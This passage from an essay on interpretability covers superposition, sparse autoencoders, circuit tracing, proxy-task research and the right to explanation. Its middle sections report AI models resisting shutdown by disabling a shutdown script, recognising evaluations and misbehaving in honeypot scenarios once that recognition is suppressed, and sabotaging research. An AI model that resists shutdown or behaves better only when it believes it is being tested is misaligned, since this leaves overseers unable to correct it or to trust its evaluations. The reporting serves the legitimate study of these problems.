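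Amodei hopes for something more modest than proof, like a medical scan that would probably catch a wide range of problems. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on the field having one within five to ten years. He sees the work as urgent because he thinks AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

### Features and superposition

The search for mechanisms began with image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that networks contain meaningful features, that the connections between features form meaningful circuits, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks. According to Evan Hubinger's summary of the paper, Chris Olah believes that machine learning should seek understanding above all, as the natural sciences do.

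A feature in this sense is something inside the network, unlike an input feature such as an applicant's income. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use the word both for a pattern of activity and for what the pattern represents. They recommend the philosophers' terms *vehicle* for the pattern and *content* for what it represents, such as wheels or the Golden Gate Bridge.

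A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them. Amodei describes a car detector in an image network that combines the activity of wheel detectors in the lower part of the car with other visual signals. Researchers could read this arrangement from the weights.

Language models were harder to interpret because most units responded to an incoherent mixture of things, though some responded to a single word or idea. Anthropic's researchers attributed this to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature across several units and letting the features overlap. Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) put superposition first among the problems to solve, ahead of scaling the methods to large models.

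Two units are enough to show how superposition works. Suppose they store three features as arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2).

Each pair of numbers gives the activity of the two units when that feature alone is on. To measure how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies the current activity by the feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the results. If only a is on, the readings are 1 for a and −½ for each of b and c. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which correctly leaves only a.

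If a and b are both on, the activity is (½, √3/2) and the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The network can still identify the two features, but it reads each at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. This condition is plausible for language, since few sentences are about both the Golden Gate Bridge and German tax law.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. Let x be the list of activity levels at one point in a language model as it processes a token. An encoder converts x into a longer list, f, of feature strengths:

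f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ).

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from f:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up directions in proportion to their strengths and then adds a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise the average, over a very large number of tokens, of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

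The first term measures how much the rebuilt activity differs from the original. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild x from many meaningless components. If λ is too large, the autoencoder leaves out things that matter. Designers usually also fix the length of each column of W_d at 1. Otherwise training could make every fᵢ smaller and every column longer, which would lower the penalty without making the description sparser.

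In the two-unit example, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the three arrows and the constants are zero. The activity (1, 0) becomes f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds it perfectly, so the loss is λ. When a and b are both on, f is (½, ½, 0) and the rebuilt activity has half the correct length, so the loss is ¼ + λ.

Training doesn't label the features a network learns, so researchers look at the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents. When there are millions of features, they have another AI model do this. Amodei's examples include a feature for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that the feature can affect what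 the model writes, which its activity alone would not show.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method is built on a theory that features are directions that add together and that only a few are active at once. Some variants, such as the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest k features, also assume that weakly active features are rarely important. If a network stores information in some other way, the method could mislead researchers. Researchers disagree about whether the features it finds are really there.

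### From features to attribution graphs

A list of active features shows what a model represents at a given point, but not how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for following these steps with a *replacement model*, a version of the language model in which more readable parts replace some of the originals.

Besides attention, a transformer contains blocks of ordinary units called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). The replacement model swaps the MLPs for a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder describes activity with a small number of active features, but it learns to predict the MLPs' output from their input instead of copying its own input. "Cross-layer" means a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

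The analysis of a single prompt goes as follows:

1. Researchers run the original model and record its activity, including its attention patterns.
2. They find the active transcoder features and measure the transcoder's errors. They add these errors back as separate "error nodes", so that the totals match the original model.
3. They hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the model's internal rescaling. The direct effects of features on one another then simply add up, and the effect of feature s on a later feature t is its strength multiplied by a fixed weight, fₛ × wₛₜ.
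4. They draw an *attribution graph*, whose points are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The arrows between the points are the direct effects. They remove the weakest parts and group similar features by hand.

Each arrow is a small feature attribution from one part of the model to another. An arrow from an error node shows that something the transcoder missed had an effect, but not what it was. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to some tokens more than others.

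Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) acknowledges that the graphs reveal a model's steps only partially, but the release allowed outsiders to check the work. With *circuit-tracer*, a free software library, anyone can build a graph for an open model, change a feature's strength and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

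### Testing a two-step answer

One of Amodei's examples is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model may reach the same answer, "Austin", by first working out the state or by simply recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Anthropic's researchers built an attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt of this kind. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features for Austin. But the graph described the replacement model, so the researchers still had to test the original model. They left "Dallas" in the prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento".

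If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state should not have produced the capital of California. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model used an intermediate step. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was probably not the only one. The experiment explains how the model answered one kind of question, but not how it reasons about geography in general.

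Gao thinks circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on large models. His team instead gives up scale for more rigour, training small language models from scratch so that most of their weights are zero. He compares the results with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained how a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". That circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and it left out the MLPs. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units.

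To test such a circuit, the team replaces all activity outside it with averages over the whole training distribution and checks whether the model still performs the task. This is a demanding test because nothing outside the circuit can respond to the particular prompt. But the models are simple by design, and Gao acknowledges that this makes their circuits hard to compare with those in existing models. He considers an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, to be within reach.

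### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Philosophers of science had a theory of mechanisms long before neural networks became important. In Williams and colleagues' summary, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. Someone who knows the mechanism can see how to change the outcome. Kästner and Crook want interpretability researchers to follow the life sciences by breaking a behaviour down into simpler functions, assigning those functions to parts and putting the system back together. Researchers did much of this in the Dallas experiment. They divided the answer into two steps, finding the state and finding its capital, located features for each, and changed one to see whether the other changed too.

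Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it seeks, which must be:

- **Model-level:** they explain the network itself, leaving aside the software around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to real parts of the network, and not just to convenient abstractions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose is not enough.
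- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show that they are wrong.

The definition excludes LIME, for example, because the linear formula that LIME fits to a model's outputs is not a part of the model.

It also leads to a stricter idea of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer match the model's actual activity there. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. One researcher thinks it carries digits, as children do at school, and another thinks it looks up answers in a stored table. Both accounts give the correct sums, so both are behaviourally faithful. Researchers can tell which, if either, is explanatorily faithful only by examining the activity inside the network.

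Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The California features met the last condition when researchers switched them on for a question about Dallas and the model answered as though Dallas were in California.

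Restricting interpretability to models limits its practical use, because many AI products are now systems in which a model calls tools, runs several times or works with other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that the behaviour of many interacting agents may be no easier to derive from studying one agent than a flock's movement is from studying one bird.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

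Scientists also use neural networks to study other things, such as proteins and galaxies. A scientist might understand such a network completely and learn nothing about its subject. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of understanding by calling a model *interpretable* to the extent that people can understand its structure, and *explainable* to the extent that they can connect its content to existing knowledge of the subject.

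Newton's law of gravity is both interpretable and explainable. Its structure is simple enough to show that closed orbits are possible whatever the strength of gravity, and its one constant has a clear physical meaning. The formulas for the density of dark matter halos, the clumps of unseen matter around galaxies, are interpretable but only partly explainable, because cosmologists know how each parameter changes the curve but not why halos have that shape. So the gap between understanding a model and understanding the world existed before machine learning, and reading a network's weights will not close it.

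The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientific understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting a model to the world, which she calls *link uncertainty*, and much less by the model's opacity. Doctors already have good evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can trace its calculations. Sullivan contrasts this with a network that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its creators suggested that it had detected effects of hormones before birth, but it could equally have picked up grooming or the way people pose for dating sites, so its accuracy explains very little without independent evidence.

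Gambhir and colleagues, however, think that scientists have to interpret some component or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to what they know. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its inner workings are extremely difficult to interpret, but scientists know it uses the fact that parts close together in a folded protein tend to have related histories of mutation. Gambhir and colleagues disagree with Sullivan less than it seems, since she accepts that scientists need a general idea of what a model is doing. Mechanistic work can also reduce link uncertainty indirectly. If researchers found that the face classifier relied on glasses and camera angles, the hormone theory would lose its support, though establishing a correct theory would still require evidence about people.

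Some researchers hope to learn new science from networks. Amodei notes that AI has improved predictions about DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists much insight, and he thinks interpretability can help supply it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine a future in which any knowledge that machines acquire can become human knowledge. This depends on a conjecture they call *explanatory optimism*, that people can understand all, or at least most, of what is important in how such a system behaves. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that it is true, and they say that a convincing case against it should make the field reconsider its direction.

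### How to tell whether anyone understands a network

Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that success stories are multiplying, yet people outside the field still respond with anything from scepticism to dismissal. One reason for doubt is that there is no agreed measure of understanding. Without one, researchers could collect appealing examples for years and not know whether they were getting closer to their goal.

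Gao replies that research on AI capabilities progressed very quickly without a settled definition of general intelligence, and that interpretability can also make do with partial measures. One such measure is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activity, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the explanation is good, the model should perform about as well as before. Another, causal scrubbing, replaces activity inside the model with activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap should make no difference.

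These tests have the advantage of not depending on whether a researcher feels they have understood something. But Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as room for progress, and he's right that it gives the field something definite to improve. It also means that nobody has yet come close to the understanding that the argument about deception requires.

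A reader who commented on Gao's essay doubted that the goal is attainable, because models absorb more detail from the world than anyone could hold in mind. Looking up the relevant details for each question would not be enough, because people would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer. Researchers would have to settle for strong but inconclusive arguments. Even these are difficult to make, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate and hide its role. The commenter wondered why anyone would still call this reduced aim ambitious, but supported most of the research and thought much of it more likely than other work to apply to future models.

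Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation has to be depends on its purpose, which is a reason to doubt that a single measure of understanding could exist. Steering a model approximately, for example, requires much less detail than guaranteeing its safety. If so, researchers can measure progress only after deciding what the understanding is for. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in that direction, giving up the pursuit of complete understanding to work on practical problems where it can measure success.

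## Interpretability as an engineering tool

Researchers can easily believe they understand a network when they don't, as the bird outlines in some saliency maps showed. One safeguard is to give the research a problem to solve. Someone who knows why a model misbehaves should be able to stop the misbehaviour, or at least predict when it will happen, better than someone who never looked inside. Researchers who take this view judge a method much more by the problems it solves than by how complete a picture it gives.

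The fullest statement of the view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the company's interpretability team published in December 2025 to explain its turn to practical problems. The team was disappointed with the results of attempts, including its own, to reverse-engineer whole networks. It also thought models had become more interesting to study because they now did worrying things that earlier models hadn't, such as recognising when they were being tested.

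### A goal, a proxy task and the simplest method

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. That aim is too broad to guide an experiment, so for each project the team picks a smaller goal along the way, which it calls a North Star. One example is stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them.

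Nobody can check progress on this goal directly, because the future models don't exist yet. The team therefore chooses a proxy task, which is something measurable on today's models. Here the proxy task is to find a current model that behaves differently in tests and stop it from doing so. Success on a good proxy task would convince a sceptical researcher that the team had made progress towards the goal.

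Proxy tasks can also test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can look for the smallest change to the prompt that makes it stop. Projects may also start from curiosity, but the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which the researcher should either have a prediction to test or move on.

The team also advises trying the simplest methods first, which were enough in its own work on shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the team read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, they found it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the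 prompt stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so the team didn't need to examine its internal activity. The explanation may not apply to other models. Researchers at Palisade, a safety organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The team bases its approach on the beliefs that making AGI go well is the main priority and that research should pay off within about ten years. The second belief depends only partly on AGI arriving soon. The team also thinks that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, which researchers take faster when they get regular feedback. A scientist who wants to understand networks for their own sake could reject the first belief and still accept the advice to test ideas against something objective, but would have no reason to prefer problems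 that matter for safety.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

In the team's main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment before releasing it in 2025. Misalignment here means a willingness to do things the model's developers would consider wrong. The rate of misaligned behavior was 0% on some tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, so it might behave worse in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

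Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes a test with 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempt the model to do wrong. In one of them, an AI assistant has been leaking its company's techniques to students and gets a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. In over 80% of the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was being tested, and it misbehaved in none of them.

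The researchers then looked for directions in the model's internal activity that might represent being in a test. They made four of these from pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said that the assistant was undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second said that it was having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the model's activity at the end of the second prompt from its activity at the end of the first gives a *steering vector*:

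v = a(test) − a(conversation).

If two units read (2, 5) after the first prompt and (0, 5) after the second, v is (2, 0). While the model worked through a scenario, the researchers pushed its activity h the opposite way at every token:

h′ = h − c·v.

In the example, this lowers the first unit and leaves the second unchanged. Choosing the strength c takes care, because too small a value changes nothing and too large a value makes the model incoherent. The researchers also suppressed ten sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content".

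Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model never misbehaved, so disturbing it in just any way does not produce the effect. Results varied a good deal between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned, unaltered | Misaligned, recognition suppressed | Misaligned, older Sonnet 4 |
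|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | at most 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | at most a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Google DeepMind describes this as a rise from 0% to roughly 8%, and concludes that the tests had been measuring the model's recognition of tests instead of its alignment. Both numbers are in the system card, but 8–9% is the highest rate that any direction produced on one set of scenarios, and most produced between 0% and 5%. Anthropic concluded, more moderately, that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests and partly because it had improved. The altered model did not do clearly worse than Sonnet 4 in any of the experiments.

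Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the vectors represented ethical behaviour as well as tests, though it thought this unlikely because the prompts used to make them don't mention good or bad behaviour. In one steered run, the model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about it, so the steering may simply have impaired its thinking. The results don't show that Sonnet 4.5 was scheming, since recognising a test might just remind a model of its principles.

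Researchers could suspect the problem from the model's answers alone. Working with its internal activity let them estimate how much the problem mattered. That would have been hard to do by writing more realistic tests, because models can often recognise text that another model wrote. The result is useful, but it required very little understanding of the model. Anthropic says it does not know the mechanism behind the effect, and Google DeepMind classes the work as controlling a model through its internals, separate from interpreting it.

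### What sparse autoencoders turned out to be good for

Google DeepMind draws a second lesson from the audit, which is that a vector made from one pair of prompts worked best, even though researchers had put enormous effort into sparse autoencoders, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts. The system card gives this only limited support. In longer simulated conversations, two directions stood out because suppressing either one caused several kinds of bad behaviour, and one of them was the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic also used different rules to set the strengths of the autoencoder features and the prompt-based vectors, so the audit was not a controlled comparison.

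The team's own experience is better evidence. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they could rebuild a model's activity from a given number of active features. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but was out of reach. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a slightly smaller error would let researchers do.

The team learned more from proxy tasks. One used probes, simple classifiers that detect a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activity. An ordinary probe can use every unit, so it may pick up on accidental patterns in its training examples. The team predicted that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to do this and would therefore work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at helping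 researchers remove particular knowledge from a model. In one study the team mentions, they seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

They did much better when researchers did not know what to look for. In a project on why models make things up, two researchers supervised by the team came across features that seemed active when the model could recall facts about a person or thing, or when it could not. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

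The team concluded that autoencoders are a powerful way to discover unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset about it. It cut back its work on autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a benchmark called AxBench, two simpler methods, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

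### Krishnan's argument that other means will do

If simpler methods often win, some problems may not need interpretability at all. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued along these lines in 2020. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her paper of the same name, gives the main steps:

1. People use words like "interpretable" without a clear meaning. Defining it as "understandable" leaves open whether people should understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification.
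2. A causal explanation is not a justification. Describing how a network's units produced an output is like answering a request for reasons by describing one's neurons.
3. People want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as reliable and fair systems.
4. There may be other ways to reach those ends.

She concludes that people should pursue the ends directly, with whatever means work.

The first premise repeats Lipton's complaint, which proxy tasks partly address, because a task can define success even if the word "interpretability" stays vague. The second is a problem for anyone who must give a person reasons for a decision, but much less of one for an engineer, who usually wants to find the cause of a fault to repair it. The third leaves out scientists who value understanding for its own sake. For everyone else, the argument depends on how often the fourth premise is true.

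A company might train an image classifier to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. The classifier might do very well on similar photographs but label a cow on a beach as a camel. An engineer can add pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass, retrain the network and measure its accuracy on new pictures of all four combinations. If it does well on all four, the engineer has fixed that fault without having to find the units that respond to sand, so Krishnan's fourth premise holds in this case.

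But the repair was easy because the engineer could guess the cause. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that opaque models are hard to troubleshoot and often give the right answer for the wrong reason, so they look excellent in training but fail in practice. In a medical scan, the misleading clue might be a faint mark that nobody would think to vary.

Interpretability can help find such a clue. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's prediction would change if one of its training examples had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too much computation, so they estimated how the model's weights would shift if one example counted very slightly more, and used that to work out the effect on the prediction. For the misread cow, this method could rank the training photographs by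 their influence on the mistake. If camels on sand topped the list, the engineer would know what to fix. Orgad and colleagues report a more recent use in robotics, where researchers removed harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data.

Repairing the data can make it unnecessary to understand the network, but engineers may need interpretability to find which data to repair. Krishnan could accept this, because she objects to treating interpretability as an end in itself and, as Pedeferri notes, does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning it.

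Her fourth premise is weakest where nobody can fully state the goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agree that some systems need no interpretability, such as those that sort mail by postal code, but argue that the need arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A lender, for example, may want a fair model but be unable to write down everything that fairness requires. It then has no complete test for fairness, and an explanation can help people notice what the stated goal left out. Lipton thought that better training objectives and measures could close some of this gap. With Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Anthropic could say what behaviour it wanted, but the model recognised the tests, so testing had become a less reliable substitute for examining the model's internals.

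### Actionability as a criterion

In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed a standard for all interpretability research. They call a piece of research *actionable* if its findings guide people's decisions towards a goal outside interpretability, and if those people would not have made the same decisions without them. The second condition incorporates Krishnan's point. An explanation is not actionable if an ordinary accuracy test would have led the engineer to add the same photographs of cows.

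How actionable a proposal is depends on how concrete it is, from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions, and on how thoroughly its authors have tested it. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods, and to check that an intervention leaves the model's other abilities intact. They count the Sonnet 4.5 audit as both concrete and well tested. Another of their examples is a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

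Proponents of actionable interpretability acknowledge that most interpretability work isn't actionable enough. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable. Most methods also need direct access to a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models usually keep private.

Their standard is broader than Google DeepMind's because it also covers improving performance and helping users such as doctors. It is relevant to more researchers but less helpful for choosing among problems, since making a model cheaper to run and catching a deceptive one both count as success.

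Orgad and colleagues also claim that nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that interpretability can establish alignment. They acknowledge that confirming a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when its weights are public.

### Objections to working on proxies

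A method can do well on a proxy task without serving the goal behind it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes down its intention to lie. The detector could get a perfect score and miss every model that lies without writing this down. The Sonnet 4.5 audit could have failed in a similar way if the researchers had searched for whichever direction caused the most misbehaviour. They might have found one that just makes a model behave badly, and learned nothing about tests. The DeepMind team's answer is to keep looking for such mismatches and change the task when they find one. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the goal concerns models that nobody has built.

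Others object that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and take a long time to become useful. A commenter on the team's essay wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. According to Orgad and colleagues' summary, the interpretability researcher David Bau likewise argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. The team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many probably do so already because they enjoy it. It admits that it can't easily tell how many people already do the more ambitious work.

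The Sonnet 4.5 audit is an awkward example for the team because it did not start with a proxy task. It started when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The team attributes his group's success to good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers could work the same way. The team may be right, but its best example supports checking discoveries on real tasks much more strongly than it supports starting from those tasks.

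A method that works on today's models may also fail on later ones. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. Another commenter expected smarter models to resist this trick, and preferred to test methods on models trained to have the abilities that future systems will probably have. The team prefers real models where they already show the problem, because specially trained ones may have quirks that do not generalise. It also expects that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models.

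Models' ability to recognise tests is still a relevant problem. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable from its internal activity. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

The deepest disagreement is about whether partial progress is enough. The team concedes it has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but thinks AGI can go well without it. The commenter who mentioned Newton wants work that could show in advance that a solution will succeed, and regards anything less as hoping to get lucky. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work, which can substantially reduce the risk even if nobody can be sure beforehand that it will.

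## Interpretability as an answer owed to people affected by decisions

Even after engineers repair a faulty model, the people it turned down may want to know what happened, and many lawyers and philosophers think those people are owed an answer. On this view, interpretability research matters because institutions need it to be accountable to *decision subjects*, the people they make automated or machine-assisted decisions about. Critics share the concern for decision subjects but doubt that explanations are the best thing to give them.

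### Explanation as one part of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

If a lender is the actor, the forum might be a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. Suppose the lender sends an accurate explanation to everyone it refuses, but nobody has the power to question its staff, overturn a refusal or impose a fine. The applicants know more than they did, but the lender is hardly more accountable. An applicant can ask questions and reach her own judgement, but about the only consequence she can impose is taking her business elsewhere, which matters little to a lender that has already refused her.

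Part of an actor's account has little to do with its models. According to Bovens (2005), the actor must first inform the forum about its tasks, results and procedures, often with justifications when something has gone wrong. A lender can use ordinary business records to report how many applicants it refuses and how often it reverses a refusal.

Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it, as Krishnan argued. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, says that explaining an act means showing how and why it came about, while merely justifying it means showing why it was permissible. Suppose a lender's network refuses an applicant because of her postcode. A full causal account of the network would explain the refusal without justifying it. The lender might instead point out that she has no income or savings, and that refusing such applicants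 is reasonable. That could justify the refusal, but it wouldn't explain it if her income and savings played no part in the decision.

Law usually calls for both a causal account of a decision and a justification for it. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) traces regulators' interest in explanations to the large role of reason-giving in law, and finds a persistent gap between what a meaningful right to explanation requires and what machine-learning systems can provide. Part of the gap surely exists because interpretability methods produce causal accounts, whereas a judge who gives reasons for a ruling is also defending it.

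### The argument from self-advocacy

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Her real-life example is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

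She treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may do at their own discretion, an idea she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. To count as a right, the limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and have a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. Her argument can be set out in steps:

1. People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which means being able to represent their interests to decision makers, adapt their behaviour to the rules, and challenge mistakes and unfairness.
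2. This interest is morally weighty in institutions that are hierarchical and that people can't realistically avoid.
3. Opaque decisions threaten it.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information.
5. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.
6. People therefore have a right to explanation against such institutions.

The abilities in the first premise require different kinds of information. People need to know the reasons for a proposed rule to comment usefully on it. To challenge a refusal, they need to know which rule the lender applied and why the lender thought it was appropriate. Vredenburgh calls both of these normative explanations. To qualify next time, people need what she calls a causal explanation, which consists of the rule and reliable generalisations about what causes the outcome the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan.

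The second premise limits the right to non-voluntary institutions. A person can avoid a shop with strange rules, but few people can do without work or credit, so Vredenburgh counts some private institutions as non-voluntary along with the state. Punishment shows most clearly why she thinks the interest is weighty. Most people accept that punishment is legitimate only if the person had a chance to obey the rules, and Josef K. had no such chance because he did not know what they were. The third premise does not depend on algorithms, so the right would also apply to a bureaucracy staffed entirely by people, which can be just as opaque.

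The fourth premise is harder to defend. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. No employer had given an explanation, but evidence of possible wrongdoing seems to have been enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint.

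Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. She needs to know the employer's reasoning before she can see what is wrong with it. This is a fair point, but the case also suggests that free legal help might do more for applicants than a more detailed rejection letter.

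Vredenburgh asks that the right include free access to experts and advocates because of a problem with the fifth premise. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one is useless to people who cannot follow it. Tailoring an explanation to each person would avoid both problems but cost too much. She proposes instead that institutions describe their rules at a high level, which Creel calls functional transparency, and that experts help people use the descriptions.

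Australia's automated system for recovering welfare payments shows how a general description of a system's method can be enough. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when she was out of work and properly claiming benefits. Once campaigners made the method public, people with irregular work could recognise and correct the mistake without a detailed account of their own case.

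In another of her examples, however, Indiana automated part of its welfare system, and people who received denials for "failure to cooperate" no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. A description of the general rules would not reveal what was missing from one person's file. The experts would also need access to individual records, which makes the right harder to fulfil than her summary suggests.

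When the stakes are high and a system distributes harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid opaque procedures that leave people no way to learn how to comply. She allows vaguer explanations when the system distributes benefits, as many hiring systems do. She also warns that explanations depend on other protections. An explanation of why the state stopped someone's welfare benefits can't help restore them without an appeals process, and a right to appeal is of little use to people who can't tell whether they have grounds.

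### The argument from legitimate power

Lazar starts from the public at large. He is concerned with systems that *govern*, meaning they set, apply or enforce an institution's rules. Courts and welfare agencies use such systems, as do social media companies when they decide what people may post and what others will see. Hiding one post may matter little, but a company that makes millions of such decisions can shape a country's public debate.

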